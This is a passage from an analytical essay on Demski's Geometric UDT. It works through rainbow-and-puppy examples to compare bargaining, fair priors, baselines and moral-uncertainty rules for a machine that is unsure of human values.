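The evidence in this example is conclusive, so neither the baseline nor the plain product depends on the prior, but the version with exponents does. If the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of 0.8, the machine makes rainbows 30% of the time in rainbow-world and gets (540, 84). As that probability approaches one, the result approaches (600, 60). The puppy hypothesis always gets at least 60, whereas an updateless machine would give it nothing at any of these probabilities.

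The restriction to policies without losses is essential, although the formulas in the post omit it. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number. Suppose the machine could also do nothing, which is worth zero under both hypotheses. Doing nothing would mean losses of 300 and 60, whose product is 18,000, twice the product for the exchange. Without the restriction, the machine would therefore do nothing. Exponents don't prevent this, because a fractional power of a negative number is generally not a real number. Nash's solution includes the restriction, and Demski assumes it when he says that bargaining can only raise what each hypothesis gets.

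### The fair prior

Demski says the chosen policy also maximizes expected utility under some prior, which he calls the fair prior. We can find its weights from the gains. Raising *V*ᵢ slightly changes the logarithm of the plain product by the size of the increase divided by the gain. If the achievable values form a convex set, the policy that maximizes the product therefore also maximizes a weighted sum, with weights

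$$w_i\propto\frac{1}{V_i(\pi^*)-V_i(\pi_b)}$$

In the version with exponents, *P*(*H*ᵢ) replaces the 1 in the numerator. The gains of 150 and 60 give weights in the ratio 2 to 5, so the fair prior is 2/7 for rainbows and 5/7 for puppies. The honest prior, meaning the probabilities the machine really assigns, is 1/2 for each.

| Policy | Expected utility by the honest prior | Expected utility by the fair prior |
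|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 375 | 214.3 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 285 | 214.3 |
| Make what humans value in each world | 180 | 128.6 |
| Always make puppies | 90 | 128.6 |

Under the fair prior, the exchange and always making rainbows have the same expected utility, so an agent that knew only that prior might pick either, or any lottery between them. The exchange is consistent with expected-utility maximization, but the agent still needs the Nash product to choose it. Demski had already agreed with a commenter on his 2018 post (written as abramdemski) who made the general point that weights can rationalize the result of Nash bargaining after the fact, but the agent doesn't arrive at it by maximizing a weighted sum.

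### What the complete class theorem guarantees

Demski's general argument that a fair prior exists relies on *complete class theorems*. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) considered statistical procedures whose risk depends on an unknown fact. He showed that, under weak conditions, for every procedure there is one that is optimal under some prior and has no higher risk, whatever the fact turns out to be.

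The version in *Complete Class* has a geometric proof for a finite number of worlds and actions. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its values in each world. Because the agent can use lotteries, the achievable points form a convex set. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, no achievable point improves on it, so a flat surface can separate the achievable points from those that would be improvements. The direction perpendicular to this surface, rescaled so its components sum to one, gives the prior.

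The proof depends on lotteries. In Demski's illustration, three actions have utilities of (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two worlds. Without lotteries, the first action is Pareto-optimal, but it doesn't maximize expected utility under any prior, since one of the others always has an expected utility of at least 5.5. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the other two, it can get an expected utility of 5.5 in each world, so the first action is no longer Pareto-optimal.

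The prior the theorem supplies may give a hypothesis no weight. A commenter on *Complete Class* imagined an agent that predicts the probability of heads and is penalized by the square of its error. Always predicting zero is Pareto-optimal, because every other prediction does worse if the coin lands tails. But an agent that gave heads any positive probability would predict more than zero. Demski conceded the point and corrected his theorem.

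On a closed convex set, every Pareto-optimal point maximizes some weighted sum with no negative weights, but some of these points may require a weight of zero. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) show in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that maximizing a series of weighted sums can reach every such point. Each round is limited to the options that tied in the previous one, and every party has a positive weight in the last. A party with zero weight in the first round can therefore only break ties. A single round with positive weights for every party is enough when the set has flat faces and corners, as it does when a machine can choose lotteries over a finite number of policies.

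A positive weight doesn't ensure that a hypothesis has any influence, though. The honest prior gives the puppy hypothesis a weight of one half, yet the best policy under that prior is to make rainbows everywhere. That policy is Pareto-optimal and consistent with the complete class theorem, so the theorem doesn't protect a hypothesis from neglect. Under Geometric UDT, the baseline and the product provide that protection.

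Demski's example of puppies and rainbows with fully nosy hypotheses shows how little the fair prior can determine. The updateful baseline of (100, 90) is already Pareto-optimal, so there are no gains to share. This baseline maximizes expected utility only when the weights are 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies, and those weights give all four policies the same expected utility, about 94.7.

The baseline rules out making rainbows everywhere, as Demski intended, because the puppy hypothesis would lose 90. But it doesn't require the machine to learn what humans value. Making the opposite in each world is also worth (100, 90), as is tossing a coin before looking and filling both worlds with whichever thing it picks. All three tie with a product of zero, so the machine would need a further rule to prefer the baseline.

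If puppies made in rainbow-world were worth 91 instead of 90, the machine could gain about half a unit under each hypothesis by always making rainbows in puppy-world and making puppies in rainbow-world 99.5% of the time. People in both worlds would almost always see the opposite of what they value. This would be a slight improvement by the standards of fully nosy hypotheses, but anyone who doubts that human values are fully nosy would see it as a disaster.

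### The choice of baseline

Demski writes that the baseline gives each hypothesis "a minimal guarantee of expected utility", but the size of that guarantee depends on the baseline. In the earlier example of an improbable minority hypothesis and a noisy signal, an updateful EDT baseline gives the majority 1 and the minority 0. This is already Pareto-optimal, so bargaining changes nothing and the minority remains unrepresented overall. With this baseline, Demski's statement that "we're not allowed to completely ignore any hypothesis" is false.

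Thompson sampling is a better baseline for the minority, since it starts from about (0.963, 0.290). Bargaining with the plain product then leads to (0.965, 0.313), because the agent now serves the minority only after a signal for it, and then just under 35% of the time. The fair prior is 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, instead of the honest 0.95 and 0.05. Under the fair prior, a signal for the minority leaves the odds exactly even, so the agent is willing to use a lottery. Of the minority's 0.313, the baseline provides 0.290 and bargaining adds 0.023.

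With exponents, bargaining adds even less. The minority gets only a twentieth of the improvement it could have had without hurting the majority, and the result is about (0.968, 0.292).

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see the disagreement point as a difficulty for any theory of this kind. When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes each agent as starting from the best outcome it could get by working alone. Moral theories cannot work alone, and bargaining between them is only a metaphor, so someone has to choose the disagreement point.

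Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several disagreement points. The *anti-utopia point* gives each theory the worst value available to it. The *random dictator point* gives each theory its expected value if the agent picks a theory at random, in proportion to its probability, and takes the option that theory ranks highest. The disagreement point could also come from outside the bargaining problem, for example from what would happen if the agent did nothing. The results for the noisy-signal example are below, with the majority's value first.

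| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Result with the plain product | Result with exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful EDT | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.963, 0.290 | 0.965, 0.313 | 0.968, 0.292 |
| Random dictator, choosing a whole policy | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.972, 0.25 | 0.992, 0.07 |
| Anti-utopia | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.95, 0.45 |

The minority's value ranges from 0 to 0.9, even though the beliefs, options and utility functions stay the same. In the exchange example with even odds, by contrast, the updateful, random dictator and anti-utopia baselines all lead to (450, 120). The choice of baseline matters much less when a compromise is good for everyone.

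Demski's practical reason for an updateful baseline is that the puppy hypothesis then does at least as well as it would have if humans had built an updateful machine. This is a good reason for someone who is actually choosing between the two machines, since the updateful one is what they would get otherwise. It is weaker as an argument about fairness. The minority hypothesis has no obvious reason to accept a baseline of zero just because updateful EDT would have ignored it.

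The anti-utopia point is more favorable to improbable hypotheses, but bad options can affect it even if nobody would choose them. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker called Abdullah is unsure whether to accept a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures or one that counts only humans. Three of the proposals he receives are worth (10, 10), (20, 0) and (15, 9) under the two theories. A fourth, to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals, is worth (−50, 0).

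Suppose Abdullah finds the theories equally probable. Without the rat proposal, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0), and he funds the proposal worth (15, 9). Adding the rat proposal lowers that point to (−50, 0). The first proposal then has a product of 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for the third, so he funds the first. Adding an option that is terrible for animals has therefore moved him to a proposal that is worse for animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would prevent this by taking the worst values from Pareto-optimal options only. Updateful EDT and Thompson sampling avoid the problem without this change, since neither would take an action that is worse than another under every hypothesis.

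A disagreement point can also give an improbable theory complete control. Suppose a theory with a probability of 99% assigns 1 to option A, 0 to option B and −1,000 to disagreement. A theory with a probability of 1% assigns 0 to A, 1 to B and −1 to disagreement. By Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, the agent takes B for certain. Compared with disagreement, the probable theory gains 1,000 from B and 1,001 from A, so moving from B to A increases its gain by only 0.1%. This can't happen in a two-option case with Demski's baseline, which is a policy the agent could follow. If the theories rank the two options differently, no lottery between the options is better than another according to both theories.

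### Hypotheses that block an agreement

No hypothesis may fall below the baseline, so even a very improbable one can block a change of policy. Demski identifies the worst case as two hypotheses with exactly opposite utility functions. Any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so neither can gain.

Suppose we add two such hypotheses to the exchange example, which differ only about whether a certain bell should ring. The exchange doesn't affect the bell, but its product is now 150 × 60 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as the baseline's, so Geometric UDT is indifferent between the exchange and the baseline. Demski confirmed to a commenter that one conflicting pair is enough to cause this failure.

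The same problem arises without any conflict. A local hypothesis that the machine can verify conclusively already gets its highest possible value under the updateful baseline. It has nothing left to gain, so adding it makes every product zero, even if the exchange leaves its value unchanged.

The agent could repair both cases simply by leaving a hypothesis out of the product if no permitted policy gives it a gain, while still refusing to let it fall below the baseline. The machine would then make the exchange again.

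This repair doesn't help when the exchange would harm the additional hypothesis, even if that hypothesis is very improbable. Suppose the machine gives a one-in-a-thousand probability to a local version of the rainbow hypothesis, which values only rainbows in its own world. The machine can't tell from the evidence whether the local or the nosy version is true. Under the baseline, the local version gets 300, its maximum, and any puppies made in rainbow-world would reduce this. The machine therefore has to keep making rainbows there, so it has nothing to offer the puppy hypothesis in return for rainbows in puppy-world, and no exchange takes place.

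A broad enough set of hypotheses will include the exact opposite of every utility function in it. Demski says no Pareto improvement is then possible, and he expects this to be common with machine learning. He suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition", a subset of the hypotheses designed to include human values with very high probability.

A winning coalition would solve the problem of the local rainbow hypothesis by excluding it, but the hypothesis would then lose its protection. If it were true, the machine would make only puppies in rainbow-world, which would be worth nothing by the standards of the true hypothesis. The designers would also have to use their honest probabilities to decide which hypotheses to exclude. Under the original proposal, an improbable hypothesis can block an agreement that is good for all the others. A coalition removes this veto but can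 leave the hypothesis with no influence, which the bargaining was supposed to prevent.

### How the hypotheses are divided

With the plain product, dividing one hypothesis into several gives it more influence. Suppose we split the rainbow hypothesis in two by a fact that the machine can't observe and that doesn't affect the value of anything. The rainbow gain now appears twice in the product, and the machine moves from (450, 120) to (500, 100), although nothing relevant has changed.

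The exponents correct this. If each half has a probability of 0.25, the product of the two factors is the original gain raised to the power of 0.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property *clone independence*. The commenter who noticed the problem with two losses also objected that an exponent gives an improbable hypothesis more weight when its gain is less than 1, since raising such a number to a small power brings it closer to 1. This doesn't affect which policy is chosen, because changing the units to make every gain larger than 1 would multiply every policy's product by the same number.

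Clone independence covers only versions of a hypothesis that gain equally from every policy. Demski claims only that the exponents make the solution "less dependent" on the division into hypotheses. In the counterfactual mugging, that division still determines whether the agent pays. The updateful baseline is to refuse Omega. If heads and tails belong to a single value hypothesis, paying gives it an average gain of $4,950, so the agent pays. If they count as separate hypotheses, paying would put tails $100 below its baseline. That rules the policy out whatever the exponents are, so the agent refuses.

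The machine that is unsure whether its values are nosy faces the same difficulty. Suppose that each set of values has a 90% chance of being fully nosy and a 10% chance of being local. If we count these as four hypotheses, the local ones block the exchange. If we count only a rainbow hypothesis and a puppy hypothesis, each uncertain about its own nosiness, the exchange is worth 0.9 × 450 = 405 to the rainbow hypothesis and 0.9 × 120 = 108 to the puppy hypothesis. Both values are above the baseline, and the product of gains is largest when the machine makes almost the full exchange, with rainbows about 5% of the time in rainbow-world. An agent using Geometric UDT therefore needs a principle for deciding which uncertainties separate parties and which fall within one, and Demski doesn't supply it.

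### One bargain or many

The result also depends on which choices the agent includes in the bargain. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also donate $1 million either to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She finds two moral theories equally probable. A total utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. A common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping homeless people.

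| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Help homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate problems, bargaining leads her to toss a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one problem, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both. The combined choice follows each theory on the question where its stakes are higher. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on grouping against bargaining, because nobody can consider all the choices of a lifetime together, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

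Geometric UDT recovers the loss from updating by grouping choices across possible observations. In *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo study the opposite arrangement, in which experts with different priors see a dataset and then bargain over a treatment. If the machine's hypotheses bargained only after conclusive evidence, the refuted one would have no probability left in either world, so there would be no exchange. Demski's machine has to settle the whole policy before it sees the evidence, and then keep making puppies in a world where it knows that humans value rainbows. If it leaves a choice out of that policy, it may miss an exchange.

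Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that Nash's rule violates the Independence axiom of expected utility theory. If two options are equally good, the axiom implies that a lottery between them is no better than either, but Nash's rule can prefer the lottery. Demski says that Geometric UDT does satisfy the theory's axioms. The two claims are compatible. Within one decision problem, the chosen policy maximizes expected utility under the fair prior, but the fair prior depends on the problem. It gives rainbows 2/7 in the exchange and 9/19 in Demski's example, so an agent that applied the rule separately to each problem would act on different priors.

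Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also worry about the kind of compromise that bargaining favours. They imagine a donor, James, who can't decide between a charity for people in poverty and one for animals. If the value of each donation is proportional to its size, Nash's rule is indifferent between splitting the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which charity gets all of it. They doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally happy with the coin toss. In Demski's example, geometric UDT is similarly indifferent between filling both worlds according to a coin toss and finding out what humans value.

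They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to maximizing expected value after rescaling the theories so that each has the same spread of values. This rule doesn't need a baseline. If we equalize the range of values among Pareto-optimal policies, it also selects (450, 120) in the exchange example when the hypotheses are equally likely. But if the rainbow hypothesis has a probability of 0.8, it recommends making rainbows everywhere, while bargaining with exponents still gives the puppy hypothesis 84. In the noisy-signal example, the rescaling rule serves only the majority, as does bargaining from an updateful EDT baseline.

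## Is it a mistake to let the prior silence a hypothesis?

When both hypotheses are fully nosy, an updateless machine makes rainbows even after seeing that humans value puppies. Demski calls this a failure and proposes bargaining as the remedy. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* disagreed that it was a failure, arguing that if each hypothesis cares about both worlds equally, there is no point in finding out which world is actual, and the machine should make rainbows because they are easier to produce.

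### What the evidence is worth to the machine

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much being able to act on it raises the agent's expected utility. With local hypotheses, the best policy that ignores the evidence is worth 50 and the best policy that uses it is worth 95, so the evidence is worth 45. If each hypothesis gives the other world a weight of *k*, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50*k*, so the evidence is worth 45 − 50*k*. That is 20 when *k* is 0.5, and zero once *k* reaches 0.9.

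So the commenter is right about what the machine's own calculation implies. If looking at the humans used any resources, a fully nosy machine would be wasting them.

The argument requires only the assumption that the machine should rank policies by prior expected utility. In an early draft of his reply, which he left below the final version, Demski suspected that the commenter had confused caring equally about both worlds with caring equally about rainbows and puppies, but the argument doesn't depend on that confusion.

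### A credence or a preference

Demski's main answer is that "50% rainbows and 50% puppies" can mean two things. It may be the best description of what someone prefers. In that case they value both, and he agrees that the machine should make rainbows. Or it may describe their credences about values they have but can't yet state well enough to build into a machine, in which case the best outcome is whatever their true values favour. If they really value puppies, a universe of rainbows is a catastrophe that the machine could have avoided, because it could see what they valued.

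The commenter replied by suggesting that if the numbers do describe credences, but both hypotheses are also nosy, we might be back to the case where the machine should make rainbows.

Every policy has the same prior expected utility for someone who is uncertain between two fully nosy hypotheses as for someone who is certain that they give half weight to rainbows and half to puppies. For the certain person, a universe of rainbows is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and a universe of puppies is worth 45, whichever world it is in. For the uncertain person, each universe adds the same amounts to the prior expected utility.

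The two cases differ only in how the score is spread. With rainbows everywhere, the person who values both things is certain to score 100, while the uncertain person scores 200 or 0, depending on their true values. An expected-utility maximizer doesn't object to this, because it measures outcomes in utility and cares only about the average. Demski's objection must therefore be to gambling with one's true values, even at favourable odds.

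He came close to saying this himself. He sees the crux as whether we should always maximize our explicit estimate of expected utility, or should sometimes take actions that we know are better by our true values without knowing what those values are. In the draft, he also concedes that the case for tying a machine's values to ours assumes that our values are not nosy. He then starts to describe another justification but breaks off mid-sentence.

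Another of Demski's remarks in the same discussion makes the distinction harder to maintain. When a reader asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values, he answered that preferences already depend on both probabilities and utilities, and that under UDT, probabilities feel more like a "caring measure", which expresses how much the agent cares about each possible branch. On that reading, a prior of one half for the puppy hypothesis partly measures how much the agent cares about the branch where it is true. Making rainbows everywhere would then be what the agent wants overall, and would not conflict with any separate credence. An updateless agent that keeps credence separate from care needs some account of what else its prior measures.

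His answer also assumes that there are true values to be found. A commenter on *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, a post claiming that brains learn about "our values" as they learn about anything else, rejects this assumption. The commenter has never eaten escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. Trying the dish would reveal what it is like to eat, but the commenter sees no real question about whether they had liked it all along. The commenter likewise thinks that someone who turns away from a thing they used to value has changed their values rather than discovered something about them. If that is correct, then in some cases there is no fact for the machine to observe, and a guarantee about true values is empty. We could still stipulate such a fact, for instance by defining a person's true values as whatever they would endorse after a certain kind of reflection,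 but the result would then depend heavily on which kind we chose.

### Is the bargain better whatever the true values are?

Demski sums up his case by saying that Geometric UDT is "better according to your true values, whatever they are". Whether that is true depends on which policy we compare Geometric UDT with.

| | Value if the rainbow hypothesis is true | Value if the puppy hypothesis is true |
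|---|---|---|
| **Demski's example** | | |
| Updating | 100 | 90 |
| Geometric UDT | 100 | 90 |
| Always making rainbows | 200 | 0 |
| **Exchange example** | | |
| Updating | 300 | 60 |
| Geometric UDT | 450 | 120 |
| Always making rainbows | 750 | 0 |

The claim is true when Geometric UDT is compared with updating, since Geometric UDT does better under both hypotheses in the exchange example and no worse under either in Demski's. But the commenter was defending the policy of always making rainbows, and the claim is false when Geometric UDT is compared with that policy. Someone who in fact values rainbows loses 100 by bargaining in Demski's example and 300 in the exchange example.

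The claim would fail for any other bargain too. If every hypothesis has a positive prior, the updateless policy is Pareto-optimal, so no alternative can beat it "whatever" the true values are.

Demski's Geometric UDT guarantees that no hypothesis does worse than it would have done under updating. At even odds, the guarantee lowers prior expected utility from 100 to 95 in his example, and from 375 to 285 in the exchange. These losses grow as the protected hypothesis becomes less probable, though they may seem reasonable at even odds. Suppose the rainbow hypothesis in Demski's example has a probability of 0.99. Always making rainbows is then worth 198 and the bargain 99.9, so the agent gives up almost half of its expected utility to secure 90 in one case out of a hundred.

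### Two defences of the guarantee

Demski says his argument has "a somewhat frequentist flavor" and compares it to looking for an unbiased estimator. An estimator is a rule for calculating a guess from data. It is unbiased if its guesses, averaged over many samples, equal the true figure, whatever that figure is.

The comparison explains his thinking because always making rainbows resembles a statistical rule that guesses 7 whatever the data are. No other rule can do better if the truth happens to be 7, so no rule is better in every case. Statisticians still reject the rule because they want one with some good property that holds for every possible truth.

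But an unbiased estimator can have larger errors on average than a slightly biased one, so statisticians often accept some bias. Someone who trusts their prior has a reason to use it. The guarantee appeals most to people who doubt that the machine's prior over values deserves that trust, perhaps because its designers had to write it down before they understood the question.

That doubt leads to the other defence, which Demski mentions but says he has not been trying to make. It relies on *Knightian* uncertainty, where the agent can't assign a precise probability. He identifies this here with infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. A common rule is then to choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set.

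In Demski's example, even a narrow range of probabilities leads this rule to abandon the all-rainbow policy. Suppose the machine's probability for the rainbow hypothesis could be anything from 45% to 55%. If the true figure is 45%, always making rainbows is worth only 90. The machine can do better by tossing a weighted coin before it looks, then filling both worlds with rainbows or both with puppies. If the coin gives rainbows a 9/19 chance, this policy is worth about 94.7 under each hypothesis, so its expected utility is the same whatever the probabilities are.

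The exchange example is less favourable to Demski. What the machine does there depends on the lowest probability that it allows for the rainbow hypothesis:

- Above 2/7, or about 0.29, it makes rainbows everywhere.
- Between 2/17 (about 0.12) and 2/7, it makes the full exchange, as Geometric UDT does.
- Below 2/17, if the highest probability it allows is above that figure, it makes mostly puppies, and gets about 159 under each hypothesis.

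The last policy gives the rainbow hypothesis barely half of the 300 it would have had under updating. Knightian uncertainty can therefore justify some protection against neglect, but not Demski's particular guarantee. Knightian uncertainty supports the exchange only when the agent's ignorance is within a middle range.

Demski also wonders whether a more thoroughly geometric approach would supply a justification. In his example, maximizing the product of the two values, with no baseline, gives 100 and 90, the same as bargaining. However, this rule avoids neglecting a hypothesis because a zero for either value makes the product zero. Someone who doubts that neglect is a mistake would doubt the rule for the same reason.

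### How much of the neglect comes from straight lines

In both examples, each additional rainbow is worth as much as the one before, so the updateless machine puts everything into rainbows if they are even slightly the better investment.

In a comment on another post, cousin_it considered two AIs that merge into one and want a result on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes. They may need a coin toss to decide which expected-utility maximizer to become if the frontier is flat, but they can settle on one without a coin toss if it is curved. cousin_it expects the frontier to be curved for realistic agents, whose preferences are more complex than wanting as much as possible of a single cake.

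The same is true of hypotheses. Suppose the machine can divide each world's resources, and the value of rainbows or puppies grows with the square root of their share, so a quarter of the resources produces half the value. Devoting all of a world's resources to rainbows is still worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, and devoting them all to puppies is still worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis. At even odds, a fully nosy updateless machine gives rainbows about 55% of the resources in both worlds and puppies 45%. This is worth about 149 under the rainbow hypothesis and 120 under the puppy hypothesis, compared with 100 and 90 for a machine that updates.

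This machine does the same thing in both worlds, whatever the evidence. Yet both hypotheses influence what it does, and both do better than they would if it had updated. An agent can therefore ignore evidence about its values and still give weight to each set of values it might have. An improbable hypothesis still gets only modest protection. If the puppy hypothesis had a prior of 5%, it would get about 0.2% of the resources, worth 8.5 out of a possible 180.

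### A good process, or preferences about one world

Another reply in the discussion of *Geometric UDT* attributes the feeling that the machine is wrong to the example's omission of people's attachment to a good process, one they trust to distinguish puppies from rainbows. According to this reply, people want to follow that process and are not really uncertain about a "platonic" right answer. A correctly built machine would also follow the process instead of weighing hypotheses. If people had no such attachment, updateless reasoning would be fine.

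One of Demski's own definitions supports this diagnosis. He defines a nosy hypothesis as one that favors the same things for someone whether or not it describes their true values. Most people who want a machine to learn their values presumably instead mean "satisfy my values, whatever they turn out to be", which is a local wish even if the values themselves aren't local.

A third commenter asked whether the example depends on human uncertainty. Maximizing the average over a prior is enough to stop the machine from learning, whatever the humans think about their own values. The same commenter proposed giving the machine preferences only about its own outputs, and called the idea a "cheap fix". On this view, the designers' mistake was to make the machine maximize the pattern it finds in the data globally instead of locally.

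Both proposals lead the machine to make what humans value in each world. The proposal that relies on a good process doesn't require anyone to say how many puppies are worth a rainbow. But someone has to specify the process, and if the machine can influence the result, it may steer the process towards an easy goal, as the child choosing a career did. The other proposal keeps an ordinary utility function, but it doesn't remove connections between worlds that come from the machine's beliefs, as in the case where Omega simulates the machine.

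If human values are nosy, both proposals also give up the gains from exchange. How much this matters depends on the consequences of the opposite mistake. The next table shows how three machines in the exchange example score by the humans' true values, with the score under the rainbow hypothesis listed first.

| Machine | If human values are fully nosy | If human values are local |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a good process or has local preferences | 300, 60 | 300, 60 |
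| Uses Geometric UDT and assumes nosy values | 450, 120 | 0, 0 |
| Uses UDT and assumes nosy values | 750, 0 | 300, 0 |

A machine that wrongly assumes human values are local achieves two-thirds of what Geometric UDT would have achieved under the rainbow hypothesis, and half under the puppy hypothesis. A machine that wrongly assumes they are nosy achieves nothing, because it makes the exchange and fills each world with what its inhabitants don't value. If *n* is the probability that human values are fully nosy, the exchange has an expected value of 450*n* under the rainbow hypothesis and 120*n* under the puppy hypothesis. It is better than matching under both hypotheses only if *n* is above 2/3.

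The possibility that human values are nosy is a good reason for Demski to keep nosy hypotheses in the prior, but with these numbers it doesn't justify acting on those hypotheses. Someone who thought nosy values were about as likely as local ones would be better off with the easy fix if rainbows are what matter, and no worse off if puppies are.

### How many puppies are worth a rainbow?

The commenter argued that rainbows are easier to make. But this argument requires comparing the value of rainbows if rainbows are what matters with the value of puppies if puppies are what matters. Demski's figures of 100 and 90 provide this comparison, but he doesn't explain where it comes from. He says that puppies are harder to make, which accounts for how many of each the machine could produce but not for what each one is worth.

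The updateless choice depends on that scale. If we divide every rainbow utility in the exchange example by three and leave the probabilities at one half, the rainbow hypothesis still ranks all policies and lotteries as it did before.

| Policy | Value under the rainbow hypothesis, divided by three | Value under the puppy hypothesis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 250 | 0 | 125 |
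| Make the opposite in each world | 150 | 120 | 135 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value in each world | 100 | 60 | 80 |

The updateless machine now makes the exchange and no longer neglects the puppy hypothesis. It makes rainbows everywhere if we divide by less than 2.5, makes the exchange between 2.5 and 7.5, and makes puppies everywhere above 7.5. In Demski's own example, changing the scale by just over 11% is enough to switch the machine from making rainbows everywhere to making puppies everywhere.

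An updateless agent's choices depend only on the product of a hypothesis's probability and its scale, so dividing the rainbow utilities by three has the same effect as dividing the odds of the rainbow hypothesis by three. Someone could therefore report an honest prior and still silence a hypothesis through an arbitrary choice of units. Geometric UDT gives the same result at any of these scales, because the evidence in the example is conclusive and so the baseline doesn't depend on the scale.

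We could instead choose the scale by a rule, such as the rescaling described earlier that gives each hypothesis the same range of values. In Demski's example, this makes all four policies equally good at even odds, so the fact that rainbows are easier to make no longer favors them. In the exchange example, the machine makes the exchange if the probability of the rainbow hypothesis is between about 0.36 and 0.625. It makes rainbows everywhere above that range and puppies everywhere below it, so the rule limits neglect but doesn't prevent it. The rule also assumes that every hypothesis has the same amount at stake, which might be false. It would give a theory on which little matters as much weight as one on which a great deal does.

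If there is a fact about how the stakes compare, the commenter can use it to make a much stronger case for rainbows. If there isn't, "rainbows are cheaper" has no clear meaning, and the machine neglects the puppy hypothesis because of a number that someone made up.

### Rules for moral uncertainty that do not use bargaining

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face the same choice when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used bargaining for this, but there are at least three other approaches. The approaches differ in how much they rely on comparisons between theories and in whether they protect less probable theories.

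*Maximizing expected choiceworthiness* treats each theory's assessment of an option as a quantity, weights it by the theory's probability, and adds up the results. Applied to whole policies before the evidence arrives, it is the same calculation as UDT's. It responds to large stakes, but it needs a common scale across theories.

*My Favourite Theory* is the view that a person should act on the theory they find most probable. It needs no comparison of stakes, and it ignores every other theory. Its consequences depend on whether the favourite is nosy. If the favourite is a local rainbow hypothesis, it is indifferent to what the machine makes in puppy-world, so the machine makes puppies there if the second most probable hypothesis breaks ties. If the favourite is fully nosy, it also determines what the machine makes in puppy-world, and the other hypotheses have no influence. Like voting by probability,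 the view also depends on how we divide the theories.

*Proportional* views give each theory influence in proportion to its probability. The usual model is a parliament in which each theory has a share of the delegates equal to its probability. In the simplest version, a lottery with the same proportions picks which theory to follow.

We can compare the rules using the exchange example in its original units and a probability of 0.51 for the rainbow hypothesis. Each rule chooses a whole policy in advance.

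| Rule | What the machine does | Value if the rainbow hypothesis is true | Value if the puppy hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | Makes rainbows everywhere | 750 | 0 |
| My Favourite Theory | Makes rainbows everywhere | 750 | 0 |
| Proportional lottery | Makes rainbows everywhere with probability 0.51, otherwise puppies everywhere | 382.5 | 88.2 |
| Geometric UDT with the plain product | Makes the opposite in each world | 450 | 120 |

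The lottery doesn't depend on the evidence, yet it does better under both hypotheses than updating, which is worth 300 and 60. It needs no common scale, and it gives the puppy hypothesis a 49% chance of being acted on. But this protection exists only before the draw. The other 51% of the time, the machine ignores the puppy hypothesis completely, however clearly it can see that humans value puppies. Someone who thinks of neglect as an avoidable catastrophe will find little comfort in the chance that existed before the draw.

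Delegates who could trade would choose the exchange over this lottery, because it is better for both sides. But then the parliament is bargaining too, and its members need to know what will happen if they fail to agree.

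## Can an agent update on some facts and not on others?

An agent could update on some facts and stay updateless about the rest. Someone might want a machine that pays Omega however the coin lands but stops making rainbows once it learns that humans value puppies. Such a machine needs a way to tell which facts to update on, and the proposals made since 2023 differ on which facts those are.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

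In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) distinguish learning that something is true from realizing that it is possible, which they call *awareness growth*. An agent may choose its policy before a relevant possibility has occurred to it. When the agent does think of that possibility, it can't simply condition on it, because the agent never assigned the possibility a probability.

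A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps its policy. An *open-minded* agent works out which prior it should have started with, given everything it is now aware of. It then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best under that prior. It is still updateless, because it doesn't condition the revised prior on its observations.

The example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, in which each player either dares or swerves. The predictor moves first, already knowing how Alice will respond. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would respond to a dare by daring, and dares if she would swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. She knows only of normal predictors, so she commits to daring. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be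 "crazy" and dare whatever her policy is.

Let *p* be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned to a crazy predictor. Always daring has an expected utility of −10*p*, because it fails only against the crazy type. Backing down has an expected utility of −1, because both types then dare. An open-minded Alice therefore backs down if *p* is above 0.1. The table compares three versions of Alice, using the revised prior to calculate expected utility.

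| Alice's method | Response to a dare if *p* = 0.05 | Expected utility | Response to a dare if *p* = 0.5 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares | −0.5 | Dares | −5 |
| Open-minded | Dares | −0.5 | Backs down | −1 |
| Updateful | Backs down | −1 | Backs down | −1 |

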